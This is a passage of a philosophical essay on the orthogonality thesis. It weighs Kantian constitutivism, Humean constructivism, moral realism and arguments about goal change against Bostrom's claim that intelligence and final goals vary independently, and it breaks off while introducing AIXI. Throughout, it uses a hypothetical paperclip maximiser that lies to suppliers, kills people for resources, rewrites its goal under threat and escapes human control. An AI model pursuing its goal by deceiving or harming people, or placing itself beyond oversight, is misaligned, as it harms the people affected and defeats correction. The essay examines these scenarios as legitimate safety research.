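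The machine might object that it is the only paperclip maximiser. If the law covers only agents who want paperclips, it will add very few false promises, and suppliers will go on giving credit. A Kantian can answer that the maxim doesn't depend on paperclips. The lie appeals to the machine because it works, and it would work equally well for someone who wanted stamps or money. For Korsgaard, the moral question behind the example is why people shouldn't use society's conventions to manipulate others for their own ends, whatever those are. This general reading of the maxim seems right, but philosophers still disagree about how general a maxim has to be, and whether the lie is condemned can depend on that.

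Kant's test doesn't depend on a forecast of what others will do, so the machine wouldn't pass it by also pointing out, correctly, that its lie won't turn everyone else into liars. Suppose an honest deal would lead to 9 million paperclips and a false promise to 10 million, and that nobody would ever find out about the lie. A faultless planner with the machine's goal would lie, so failing Kant's test needn't be a sign of poor planning.

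So far the test has condemned only the means. If the machine buys its wire and pays for it, its end is the same, but everyone could act on that maxim and the machine would still get its wire. Korsgaard makes the general point with an example from Plato, comparing three maxims: keeping my weapon because I want it, refusing to return your weapon because I want it, and refusing to return your weapon because you have gone mad and may hurt someone. Only the second is bad. It has the same purpose as the first and the same act as the third, so the fault must lie in how the act and the purpose fit together.

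A maximiser's commitment usually goes further than this, because it will make paperclips by any means. That maxim does fail the test. If everyone pursued a favourite object by any means, stamp collectors would steal the machine's steel, and the machine can't will that. But the maxim fails because it permits any means, so a hobbyist who loves making paperclips and pays her bills still passes.

The formula of humanity rules out more. The supplier can't agree to a fraud he doesn't know about, so the machine uses him merely as a means. It would do so much more drastically if it turned him into paperclips. The formula also makes respect for people a limit on every other end, and Kant thought we must adopt the happiness of others as one of our own ends. An agent whose *only* final goal is paperclips accepts neither requirement. So the formula condemns the maximiser's ends because of the priority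 they give to paperclips, not because they include paperclips. Kant's view of good and evil was similar. As Korsgaard explains, he held that everyone acts on both morality and self-love, and that a person is good or evil depending on which one they make the condition of the other.

Kantian ethics rules out some ends because of their content. If someone wants to humiliate people for its own sake, no choice of means will make that end compatible with respecting them. Kantian ethics allows someone to make paperclips, count grains of sand or calculate the decimals of pi, as long as respect for people takes priority.

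### A house that leaks

A Kantian who says all this must still explain what happens to an agent that breaks the moral law. Korsgaard answers that the law is constitutive of action, meaning that it is part of what acting is. The word "constitutive" can mislead because it covers two quite different relationships.

One example is the relationship between gold and its atomic number, 79. Having that number is a constitutive condition of being gold, meaning a condition that a thing must meet to be of that kind. *Constitutivism without Normative Thresholds* points out that a metal with atomic number 82 is therefore not gold at all, rather than defective gold.

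The purpose of a house is to shelter people, and its walls and roof form a house because their arrangement lets them do this. In her 2009 book *Self-Constitution*, Korsgaard stresses that someone can build a house badly. A house with a leaking roof is still a house, but it fails by a standard that comes with being a house, so nobody has to add a separate rule against leaks. Keeping out the rain is a constitutive standard, which a poor member of the kind can fail to meet.

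If the moral law were a constitutive condition of action, nobody could do wrong. A swindler who broke it wouldn't be acting at all, so there would be no action to blame him for. *Constitutivism without Normative Thresholds* describes a similar worry about the philosopher David Velleman's theory. If every action must aim at autonomy, and nothing counts as an action without autonomy, then every action achieves its aim and none is open to criticism. Korsgaard avoids this problem by treating the principles of practical reason as standards that people can try and fail to meet. Michael Garnett explains in a review of the book that, in her view, anyone who is trying to act is thereby trying to conform to these principles.

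A paperclip maximiser that lies and kills is therefore a defective agent, in roughly the way that the leaking house is a defective house. Because such a machine still acts, Kantian constitutivism doesn't make bad goals impossible and counts as a rationalist objection. The comparison makes the defect sound more practical than it is. A leak gives the people inside a reason to repair it, but immorality needn't interfere with anything the machine is trying to do. Korsgaard names effectiveness and morality as two ways in which rational action can be perfect, and Bostrom's thesis requires a machine to have only effectiveness.

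A Kantian might reply that enough defects would destroy an agent altogether, just as a pile of planks is not a house at all. Korsgaard thinks that bad action tends to pull an agent apart. In *Self-Constitution* she describes a student who sits down to study, goes out for a walk because he is restless, and is then drawn from one distraction to the next without finishing anything. He is barely an agent, and he is also incompetent. But she also discusses Plato's tyrant, whose soul is ruled by a single obsessive desire and who will do anything to satisfy it. The paperclip maximiser resembles the tyrant much more than the student. It is unified enough to carry out a long-term plan, even though it may lack the unity that comes from governing oneself by a law fit for everyone.

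### Why be an agent?

David Enoch raised a famous objection to constitutivism in 2006. Even if the moral law is a standard of agency, someone could say that they would rather be a "shmagent", which does much the same things as an agent but doesn't aim to meet agency's standards. Similarly, if a builder tells you that your shed makes a poor house, you can reply that you wanted a shed. To criticise the shmagent, a Kantian would need to show that there is a reason to be an agent. That reason can't come from the standards of agency, because the shmagent is asking why those standards matter. If it comes from somewhere else, the Kantian didn't need to appeal to the nature of agency.

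Paul Guyer, a Kant scholar, asks much the same question, according to Erkan. If we ought to do something because being an agent requires it, why should we care about being agents? Guyer thinks Korsgaard must either face an endless series of such questions or fall back on a basic objective value, which she wanted to avoid.

Constitutivists reply that nobody can opt out of agency. As Garnett puts Korsgaard's point, we have no choice but to act, because whatever results from a choice is an action. A chess player can leave the game and do something else, but a person who decides to stop being an agent has still made a decision. Likewise, a shmagent who asks for a reason to be an agent is already looking for reasons, which only an agent can do.

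Enoch answers that being unable to leave a game doesn't give you a reason to play it well. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess for the rest of his life could move the pieces legally without caring whether he wins. If told that he is playing badly, he can agree and carry on. Constitutivists may reply that the prisoner can judge the game by his other concerns, whereas nobody has a standpoint outside agency. That is true, but it shows only that we can't avoid choosing for reasons of some kind, not that those reasons must be moral.

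The reply is weaker still when applied to machines. Korsgaard's argument starts from beings that step back from their impulses and question them. A machine could reason very well about steel, markets and human psychology without ever questioning whether its goal gives it a reason to act. Such a machine would never have been a reflective agent, so it would have nothing to opt out of. A Kantian could decline to call it an agent, but it would still pursue its goal.

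### Thin agency and thick agency

This is an instance of a wider dilemma for Kantians. If "agency" means something thin, such as choosing means to ends, then every capable planner has it, but no morality follows from it. If it means something thick, such as seeing yourself as one member of a community of rational beings, then morality may well follow, but a capable planner need not have it. *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism* (Samuel 2023) describes a near-consensus that no account of agency is both thin enough to be uncontroversial and rich enough to yield morality.

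Samuel thinks this misjudges Korsgaard's aim, which was to explain how moral requirements bind us, not to derive morality from premises that nobody could doubt. Her answer is that they come from our capacity to govern ourselves. If they were simply facts out in the world, it would be unclear what they had to do with us. This is a good defence of her project, but it doesn't help a Kantian refute Bostrom, because an explanation of how morality binds reflective beings can be correct even if some very capable machines aren't reflective beings. Samuel also accepts that agency alone doesn't determine which particular things we ought to do.

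Another Kantian answer is to include more in the concept of agency and argue that the addition is necessary. Samuel develops an idea from Kant's successors Fichte and Hegel, that to be an agent you must stand in relations of mutual recognition with other people. He thinks this would also explain why we have duties *to* other people, whereas Korsgaard's account risks turning every such duty into a duty to oneself. Bachman (2018) makes the related argument that the moral law is a constitutive principle of shared agency, the kind we exercise when we act together.

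Human beings learn to reason by growing up among people who talk to them and hold them to account. But someone can have the skills of joint action without respecting the people he works with. A confidence trickster can work with his victims for years, knowing exactly what they expect of him and keeping his promises for as long as it benefits him. Either his dealings with them count as mutual recognition, in which case mutual recognition doesn't guarantee decent ends, or mutual recognition requires something more, and it is hard to see why a capable machine would need it.

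Sharon Street accepts the thin side of the dilemma. Like Korsgaard, she is a constructivist, so she thinks facts about reasons depend on what follows from the standpoint of someone who values things. She calls her version Humean because she thinks no particular values follow from valuing as such. Valuing does have a structure. Someone who claims to care about health above everything and knows that exercise is the only way to get it, but sees no reason at all to exercise, doesn't really value health. But the content of a person's values has to come from what that person already values.

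Street applies this view to a case imagined by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, a perfectly coherent Caligula who aims only to make other people suffer as much as possible. Street accepts that he would have most reason to torture people and would be making no mistake by his own standards. On this view, a coherent paperclip maximiser would likewise have most reason to make paperclips. We could hate what it did and try to stop it, but we couldn't call it irrational. Many people find the verdict on Caligula so implausible that they count it against the theory. Street thinks the verdict seems worse than it is, because real people are nothing like him and nearly all of them care about others.

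Street's view is therefore a form of constitutivism that agrees with the orthogonality thesis. To choose between her view and Korsgaard's, we need to know whether the value of humanity is implicit in every choice. This is the weakest point in Korsgaard's argument when the chooser isn't human.

### Could a machine rationally change its final goal?

Most writers on AI risk think that a rational machine would keep whatever final goal it started with. Wolfhart Totschnig calls their reasoning the finality argument in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020). According to this argument, adopting a different goal would be a mistake by the standard of the goal an agent already has, as it would be for the mind that wanted only titanium cubes. Totschnig replies that an artificial agent could have autonomy in Kant's sense, the capacity to give itself law. He argues that an agent's goal depends in two ways on its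 understanding of the world.

The first concerns what the goal means. Totschnig borrows a question from the philosopher Steve Petersen: does something still count as a paperclip when there is no paper left, and nobody left to clip it? A superintelligence that answered no would have a reason to leave some people and paper in existence. Precise technical definitions don't solve this problem, because they rest on scientific theories, as the definition of the metre does when it refers to light, a vacuum and the second. If those theories turn out to be confused, a goal that relies on them will need reinterpreting, as we would struggle to carry out an instruction about phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things. Taylor and others make a similar point about translating goals into a new physics. This argument gives good reason to expect a machine's goals to drift,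 but no reason to expect them to become more moral.

The second way concerns whether the goal is valid. Totschnig argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if some higher value supports it, and would therefore adopt only goals that its values supported. Those values would depend on where values come from. Philosophers disagree about whether they come from the objective world, reason itself (the Kantian answer), an agent's evolutionary history or its own will. Totschnig expects the machine to change its original goal whichever answer is right.

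Totschnig calls this argument incontrovertible, but a machine could know that human beings expect goals to have a justification, and could write an excellent essay on the subject, without demanding one for its own goals. The demand also can't apply at every level, because any higher value that justified a goal would then need justifying too. Korsgaard offers the value of humanity as the stopping point. A paperclip maximiser would stop at paperclips, and Totschnig doesn't show that this would be wrong.

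Louise Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, replied to him from the standpoint of computer science. She agrees that machines may well change their goals, but for a more mundane reason. The finality argument assumes an agent that can predict exactly what its actions will do, and no such agent can exist. A real machine has to work with imperfect models and shortcuts, so it might change its own goal by accident. It might even do so deliberately, if it doesn't simply choose whatever its model rates highest. She also finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence with a completely rigid idea of a paperclip, but doubts that this proves there couldn't be one.

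Dennis disputes Totschnig's claim that an agent with a fixed final goal can't be fully autonomous. A machine whose highest goal is the good of humanity might make paperclips until there are enough, then turn to something more useful. Its highest goal never changes, yet most people would call it autonomous. She also questions his assumption that a machine would have to discover its values for itself, since engineers already build systems in which one component holds ethical rules and can veto another's proposals. If people could state values accurately and install them this way, a machine might revise its lesser goals freely and still be friendly.

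Totschnig concludes that we needn't fear a paperclip maximiser and can't hope to control a superintelligence. His argument better supports the claim about control. If a machine can reinterpret or replace its goal unpredictably, its makers can't rely on the goal they gave it. But a machine that gave up paperclips might adopt another goal that also took no account of people. And Bostrom's thesis would still hold even if most intelligent agents changed their goals. To refute it, a Kantian would have to show that every sufficiently intelligent machine must question its final goal and reject it if it fails Kant's tests.

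## Would knowing the moral truth move a superintelligent agent?

Korsgaard looks for the source of morality in the nature of choice. Moral realists think that moral truths hold whatever anyone chooses or wants, much as 7 is prime whether or not anyone cares. If they are right, an extremely intelligent machine might discover these moral truths along with other truths. Some realists expect that it would then change its goals.

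### The argument from moral realism

The most careful statements of this argument come from two people who don't accept it. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, treated moral realism as one of four possible sources of weakness in the standard account of what machines would want. Dung later reconstructed the argument in more detail. It has three premises:

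1. Moral realism is true.
2. A superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than any human in virtually every domain, would know the moral truths.
3. Whoever sincerely judges that they ought to do something is thereby at least somewhat moved to do it (motivational internalism).

It follows that a superintelligence would be at least somewhat moved to do what is right, though it might still not do it. A smoker who judges that he ought to stop may feel some pull towards stopping and still light another cigarette. To conclude that a superintelligence would act morally, a realist has to add that its moral motive would outweigh its other motives.

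Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, includes this step in his definition of internalism, on which knowing the moral truth "compels" anyone to act on it. He calls the whole combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and is sceptical of it. If it were true, he remarks, the universe would be wonderfully benign, because the laws of nature would allow matter to become intelligent and also guarantee that anything intelligent enough worked for the good.

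The Tall Order would rule out far more goals than the relevance argument, which excluded little beyond indifference to one's own survival. Häggström, who credits the idea to Armstrong, pictures a machine's changing goals as a path through the space of all possible goals. Such a path could end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, whereas the Tall Order implies that every path ends at the goal morality prescribes, or at one of a few such goals if morality leaves some choices open.

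That goal might not include us. Hedonistic utilitarians believe that the right thing to do is whatever produces the most pleasure minus suffering. If they are right, a superintelligence would have a strong moral reason to turn all available matter into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently, and human brains surely aren't the most efficient way to produce it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested keeping the Milky Way for humans and animals and giving up the other hundred billion galaxies. But designers could arrange this compromise only if they could choose their machine's values, and the Tall Order implies that they couldn't.

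### Parfit's man and his Tuesdays

A realist who argues that intelligence leads to decent goals must first show that a final preference can be irrational in itself, and not just because it depends on a mistake. The usual example is Parfit's man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He chooses the more painful of two operations because it falls on a Tuesday, though he knows that he himself will feel the pain and that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar. Parfit thought this irrational because the man prefers the worse of two pains for no reason. If Parfit was right, our reasons don't all come from what we happen to want, since the man's choice gives him exactly what he wants.

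In Parfit's version, the man minds pain as much as anyone once Tuesday arrives, which makes planning harder for him. If he has a painful appointment on Wednesday, then on Monday he will pay £10 to move it to Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he will pay another £10 to move it back, leaving him £20 poorer with the same appointment. To be the superb planner that Bostrom thinks he could be, he would have to stop his Tuesday self from undoing his plans. A paperclip maximiser doesn't have this problem, because its goal doesn't change from day to day.

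Sharon Street, who accepted that a coherent Caligula makes no mistake by his own standards, has also defended a version of Parfit's man. The philosopher Richard Chappell describes her defence in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Street imagines Indy, whose attitude to Tuesdays stays the same all week. On Tuesdays he is detached from pain and doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way, like a monk who stays calm while hot coals burn him. It therefore seems quite reasonable for him to schedule painful operations for that day.

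Chappell objects that Indy hardly suffers on Tuesdays, rather than being indifferent to suffering then. If his captors locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him. To separate indifference to suffering from hardly suffering, Chappell offers Indy a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. A machine makes sure his detachment doesn't help, for example by convincing him that Tuesday is Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, but if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

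Street could still say about this Indy what she says about Caligula. But most people will side with Parfit, and we can grant for the sake of argument that some final preferences are irrational. The realist then has to show that greater intelligence would remove those preferences.

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023), in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, thinks that knowing the moral truth would move a superintelligent agent. The blogger argues that Parfit's man, if he were fully rational, would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. By the same reasoning, a mind ten million times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would change its goal accordingly. The blogger doesn't claim to be sure, and gives the orthogonality thesis roughly even odds of being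 true.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "fully rational" to "vastly smarter". Parfit designed his example so that the man has every relevant fact and makes no logical error. Extra intelligence would bring him new facts and better plans, but none of those facts would bear on the choice. The same features that make the example work as a case of irrational preference therefore give us less reason to think that intelligence would cure it.

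Bentham's Bulldog believes that reasoning lets us grasp new truths as well as make our beliefs consistent, so someone who saw nothing wrong with the man's preference could come to see the problem by reflecting. Even if this is right, the example concerns a person's own pain, which is probably the easiest thing to recognise as bad. To extend the argument to other people's welfare, the blogger relies on a more controversial argument of Parfit's, that the distinction between oneself and others is arbitrary. A machine that can't feel pain could not even start from the badness of its own pain.

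### Would a superintelligence know what is right?

Moral truths could exist without anyone being able to discover them. The best argument Bentham's Bulldog gives that a superintelligence would discover them is a comparison with mathematics. A machine clever enough to take over the world would have to know calculus. It couldn't have learned that calculus is correct just by looking at physical objects, so it must be able to discover abstract truths, and moral truths may be among them.

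But mathematical mistakes tend to get noticed. A false theorem sooner or later contradicts something else, a computer can check a proof line by line, and a bridge may collapse if an engineer gets the calculus wrong. A machine that considered paperclips the highest good wouldn't have to contradict itself, and that belief wouldn't make its bridges collapse. Consistency alone doesn't distinguish moral truths from moral falsehoods that fit together, so a machine could reason perfectly from a bad starting point and never correct it. This supports one of Bostrom's replies, that even unlimited intelligence may not guarantee the moral beliefs that are supposed to motivate an agent.

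Another argument for the knowledge premise is that a dangerous machine would have to understand morality to predict people. If it planned to turn them into paperclips, it would need to know what would outrage them and whom they would fight for. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds it strange that such a machine would master moral philosophy to deceive us better, yet never apply any of it to its own goal. But to predict people, the machine strictly needs to know only what they *think* is wrong. An anthropologist can learn which foods a community forbids, and predict who will refuse which dishes at a wedding, without believing that eating those foods is wrong.

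Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon pose a similar puzzle about a superintelligent machine that wants to win at Go. They ask why it could work out that killing everyone would improve its chances, but not that killing everyone is bad. Häggström replies that a very intelligent machine also avoids false beliefs, such as the belief that the Moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" only means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone isn't bad, and the machine won't conclude that it is. A moral realist will say that killing everyone is bad in another sense, whatever the machine wants. So we can't say whether a superintelligence would conclude that killing everyone is bad without first deciding whether moral realism is true.

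A realist can also argue that a superintelligence must outperform humans in ethics because, by definition, it outperforms them in virtually every domain. This makes the knowledge premise easier to defend, but only for machines that fit the definition. A machine that was much better than people at planning but no better at ethics could still be extremely dangerous.

### Would it care?

Suppose the machine knows the moral truth. Häggström imagines telling the Go-playing machine that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments. It could agree, add that it cares about Go and not the Ten Commandments, and carry on. Internalists think nobody who sincerely makes a moral judgement can respond to it this way.

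The standard objection to internalism is the amoralist, an agent who can reason well about morality and is unmoved by it. Dung mentions people who write excellent ethics papers and give good moral advice, but feel no inclination to do what they say one ought to do. Psychopaths may be real examples. Externalists can easily describe such people, because they think a person can sincerely make a moral judgement without being moved at all.

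Strong internalists usually grant that amoralists exist but deny that they make real moral judgements. R. M. Hare suggested in 1963 that some people use "ought" as if in inverted commas, so that "I ought to help" means roughly that others call helping a duty. Other internalists think that an amoralist hasn't properly mastered the word "ought".

Dung uses this point against the realist argument. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and it doesn't predict what any particular mind will do. A club may count people as members only if they have paid, but that rule doesn't make anyone pay. If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, a strong internalist can conclude only that it wasn't sincerely judging that killing is wrong.

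The argument works only if "know" means the same thing throughout, but it can mean two things here. In a weak sense, a machine knows that killing is wrong if it can give the right answers about killing and defend them. Bentham's Bulldog observes that GPT-4 could already talk about morality as coherently as about other subjects, so a superintelligence would plausibly have this kind of knowledge. But an amoralist has it too and isn't moved. In a stronger sense, nobody knows that killing is wrong unless the thought moves them. Internalism is then true by definition, but the machine's ability to answer questions is no longer a reason to think it has the knowledge.

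A realist might reply that the amoralist misses something real, like a colour-blind person who has learned that people call ripe tomatoes red, and that a superintelligence shouldn't have such gaps in its understanding. Bostrom's reply about a missing faculty applies here. An agent that couldn't grasp moral facts might still plan faultlessly, just as a colour-blind chemist with a spectrometer can sort dyes as accurately as anyone else. To answer Bostrom, a realist would have to show that planning and prediction depend on the missing faculty.

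Many internalists hold a weaker view, which Dung calls conditional internalism, that a moral judgement moves people if they are psychologically normal, or if they are practically rational. Nobody should expect an artificial mind to be psychologically normal. Whether it would be practically rational depends on what that means. If it means being good at achieving one's goals, an amoralist can be practically rational and conditional internalism looks false. If it means being moved by what one judges one ought to do, conditional internalism is trivially true, and we still don't know whether the machine would be practically rational in that sense.

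### Would the moral motive win?

Bostrom points out that even a machine with a sincere moral motive might have stronger desires that override it. A machine that dislikes killing a person exactly as much as losing 1,000 paperclips wouldn't kill someone to make 900 paperclips, but it would to make 1,100. Internalism in its usual form requires only that the machine have some aversion to killing, however weak.

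A weak motive could still save us if saving us took few resources. Leaving one galaxy in a hundred billion untouched would mean giving up only 0.000000001% of the machine's resources, so we would be safe if it were willing to give up even a billionth of them for us. But the machine in the example values each life at 1,000 paperclips, however large its resources are. It therefore values 8 billion people at 8 trillion paperclips, or about 8 million tonnes of steel if each paperclip weighs a gram. The Earth contains far more iron than that, so the machine would take the iron rather than spare us.

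Bentham's Bulldog has two answers to Bostrom. The first is that developers train modern AI systems instead of writing values into them, so they can't simply install an overriding desire. This is true, but training might produce one by accident, and it could be strong even though nobody chose it. The second is that people have used reflection to overcome evolved instincts, and an AI could do the same. People do change their minds this way, but they usually start with some concern for others, whereas the paperclip maximiser has none unless the realist is right that knowing the moral truth would create it.

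Dung considers why humans revise their final goals if a superintelligence would not. He suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those to breathe and eat, which we don't revise. This isn't very convincing, since people on hunger strike put something above eating. His better suggestion is that training seems to fix the goals of many AI systems by a process that doesn't involve their reasoning, and human goals may not arise in this way.

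The finality argument, which Totschnig rejects, implies that a paperclip maximiser would normally keep its goal. But the same reasoning can sometimes favour changing it. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI captures the maximiser and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The captor threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it comes across if the maximiser refuses, and offers to build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it obeys. Obeying would lead to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal.

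The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems were worth more and change its goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never really have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He has since admitted that this answer is somewhat circular. It takes for granted that a machine can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which the Tall Order denies. So a defender of orthogonality can't defeat the realist with the finality argument alone, and also has to find fault with the realist's premises.

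### How popular are the premises?

Dung notes that the premises are fairly popular among experts. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 65.35% of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41.18% accepted or leaned towards internalism. The realist argument needs both. These figures don't tell us how many metaethicists hold both views, but they do set limits. At most, every internalist is also a realist, which gives 41.18%. At the other extreme the two groups overlap as little as possible, which gives

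65.35% + 41.18% − 100% = 6.53%.

If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both (0.6535 × 0.4118 ≈ 0.27). The real share is probably lower, since Dung thinks it is clear that being a realist makes someone more likely to be an externalist.

If moral truths don't depend on what anyone wants, then a moral judgement is a belief about how things are, like a belief about the weather. According to Hume, no belief moves anyone without a desire. A realist who agrees with Hume should therefore expect some people to believe that an act is wrong and not care, which makes the realist an externalist. An internalist who agrees with Hume will tend to conclude that moral judgements aren't just beliefs but express something like approval or disapproval, which usually means giving up realism. To be both a realist and an internalist, a philosopher normally has to reject Hume's view and hold that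 some beliefs can move us by themselves. Some philosophers do, but the realist argument then depends on this extra claim.

Among philosophers in general, PhilPeople's *Moral motivation* records an almost even division in 2020, with 41.0% for internalism and 39.3% for externalism. Opinion had moved towards externalism since 2009. In a comparison of similar departments, support for internalism fell from 34.9% to 29.6% and support for externalism rose from 29.8% to 33.2%. (These figures are lower partly because they also count people who skipped the question.)

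Even 6.53% may overstate support for the argument. The survey question didn't distinguish strong internalism from the conditional kind, and many philosophers probably had humans in mind when they answered. It also didn't cover whether a moral motive would outweigh all others, and hardly anyone believes that it does in humans.

Häggström draws a practical conclusion from this uncertainty. We should give the Tall Order some probability between zero and one, which lowers the risk of catastrophe without removing it. If t is the probability that the Tall Order is true, r is the risk if it is false, and m is the chance that morality itself requires getting rid of us, then

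total risk = (1 − t) × r + t × m.

With t at 30%, r at 20% and m at 5%, the total is 15.5%. The Tall Order would make little difference unless someone were very confident of it. In *Superintelligence 9*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one writer is inclined to accept a version of the realist argument but still recommends proceeding "as if" the orthogonality thesis were true.

The two sides don't differ much about the danger. Bentham's Bulldog, who thinks moral realism is probably true, gives AI about an 8% chance of ending humanity. Häggström, who is sceptical of the Tall Order, puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at around 10%.

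### Do moral and general abilities develop together?

Peter Railton's suggestion avoids most of these difficulties because it doesn't depend on moral judgements having a special power to motivate. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. He thinks this sensitivity may have the same root as the capacity to respond to evidence. If it does, engineers might find the sensitivity hard to remove from a highly general system "without serious impairment" of the system's other abilities.

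This could happen in people. A child who learns to notice that a friend is upset is also learning to predict what the friend will do next, and a child who never noticed such things would often misjudge people. Dung reports that Railton also cites evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. Such entanglement would make decent goals likely, but not certain, in intelligent systems.

Dung again answers that being good at moral reasoning is different from caring about its conclusions. This is a strong answer when it comes to detecting moral features, since a confidence trickster may be very good at noticing that someone is lonely and will use it against them. But Railton's definition also includes responding appropriately, which the trickster doesn't do. Railton suggests that the appropriate response tends to develop along with general ability. Dung's distinction doesn't refute this, because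 two things can be distinct and still develop together, as height and weight do in children.

Whether they do develop together is an empirical question, and the human evidence is hard to interpret. The deficits of psychopaths may show only that human brains use some of the same circuits for both fear and concern for others. A machine might have separate mechanisms for each, or no fear at all.

Dung also mentions Aaronson's historical argument that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, with the physicist Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. This may show that intelligence helps people see through a vicious ideology. But the regime had dismissed Jewish academics, so many of the scientists who left Germany had little choice. It also kept plenty of very able people, including Wernher von Braun and his engineers, who developed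 the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, which slave labourers assembled.

Evidence from machines could be more direct. If Railton is right, training that removes a system's ethical responses should also make it noticeably worse at tasks unrelated to ethics.

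## Do the two kinds of objection fail for different reasons?

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis tend to give every critic the same few replies, but a reply that answers a rationalist objection can leave a constitutive one unanswered. Four replies are worth testing against both kinds of objection: intelligence is only skill in choosing means, capable agents with arbitrary goals could exist, an agent has no motive to change its goal, and the critic's premises rule out too little.

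### What counts as intelligence

Armstrong thinks that even the word "intelligence" has too many connotations. He would prefer "efficiency", meaning the ability to solve problems with limited knowledge and resources. The choice of word matters, he argues, because it sounds plausible that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all "superefficient algorithms" designed by humans would carry out the same task. He also repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

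We can test both kinds of objection with his substitution. A Kantian says that no fully rational agent would put paperclips before people. If we replace "fully rational" with "efficient", we get a claim that Kantians have no argument for and mostly don't believe. An enactivist says that no agent without concerns of its own could be intelligent in an open-ended world. Replacing "intelligent" with "efficient" doesn't change this claim, because it was already about efficiency. The narrow definition therefore sets aside most rationalist objections, but an enactivist can accept it and still make the same objection.

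Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the narrow definition creates a problem for the standard argument for existential risk. They reconstruct that argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises, but think that each uses "intelligence" in a different sense. The first concerns general intelligence, the kind people have, at a higher level. The second concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. Because the meaning of "intelligence" changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

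They think the obvious repair, using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout, fails with either meaning. If both premises concern general intelligence, a superhuman intellect should be able to question its goal and abandon it, just as a person brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether that was a good way to spend a life, and stop. If both concern instrumental intelligence, a superhuman program need not be dangerous. Programs already play Go far better than any human and threaten nobody, because their abilities are limited to the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to reason about things outside the game and work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that a bribe might help.

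They compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They argue that a machine would have to think like the general to threaten humanity. They think any line that kept such a machine from also considering whether its goal was worth pursuing would be arbitrary. Their argument belongs partly to each kind of objection, since it starts from the frame problem and ends with reflection on goals.

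Häggström answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. All his paperclip maximiser's reasoning, even about whether to change its goal, serves the goal of making paperclips, and he would find it hard to name any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. He considers four ways a superintelligence might fail to reform itself. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to but not do so, reflect without ever revising them, or revise them without acting on the result. He rejects the first because a superintelligence can by definition do whatever people can, and the last because a machine's goal is whatever it acts towards. Whether it would often reflect on its final goal may depend on its design. He relies mainly on the idea that it would almost never revise that goal. He doesn't think people's flexibility about goals is a sign of greater intelligence,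 and he says they try out one purpose after another partly because they don't know clearly what they want.

The general's case suggests that the line isn't arbitrary. She asks whether a battle is worth fighting because the answer affects the war. A machine whose goal is to win at Go has the same kind of reason to ask about its electricity supply. It has no such reason to ask whether Go matters, because the answer wouldn't help it win. An instrumental reasoner can therefore ask much broader questions and still have a principled place to stop. Engineers might be unable to build a machine that freely rethinks its lesser goals but never revises its final one. That may well be true of many designs, but it is a claim about what is likely and needs evidence from real systems.

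Müller and Cannon also consider a machine that sees that its goal is wrong but isn't motivated to change it. They think anyone who relies on this possibility no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. But such a machine would be an example of the thesis, since it would combine great intelligence with a bad goal.

Some rationalists reject the narrow definition of intelligence. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, hold that a machine that doesn't do what there is good reason to do "isn't really an intelligent machine", however sophisticated it is. They would say this even of a machine that faithfully gave people what they wanted, if people wanted something pointless. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) instead holds that such a machine's intelligence is unimpaired but that it lacks wisdom, which includes asking whether a goal deserves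 pursuit.

These two descriptions imply the same behavior from the machine, so they differ only in wording. Whichever we use, we have the same reasons to worry about the machine. Wright and Sparks do have a further point about what researchers should aim for, which is that building such machines isn't necessarily progress in AI. Bostrom could agree with that. To contradict him, they would have to show that a machine that can't judge ends will also be bad at choosing means.

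### Agents that could exist

The most direct way to defend a claim about possibility is to produce an example. Armstrong starts with AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how the world works and drops those that conflict with what it has observed. Each remaining program q gets a weight of 2^−ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so a 10-bit program counts for 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. Leaving out some detail, AIXI then chooses the action a with the highest value of

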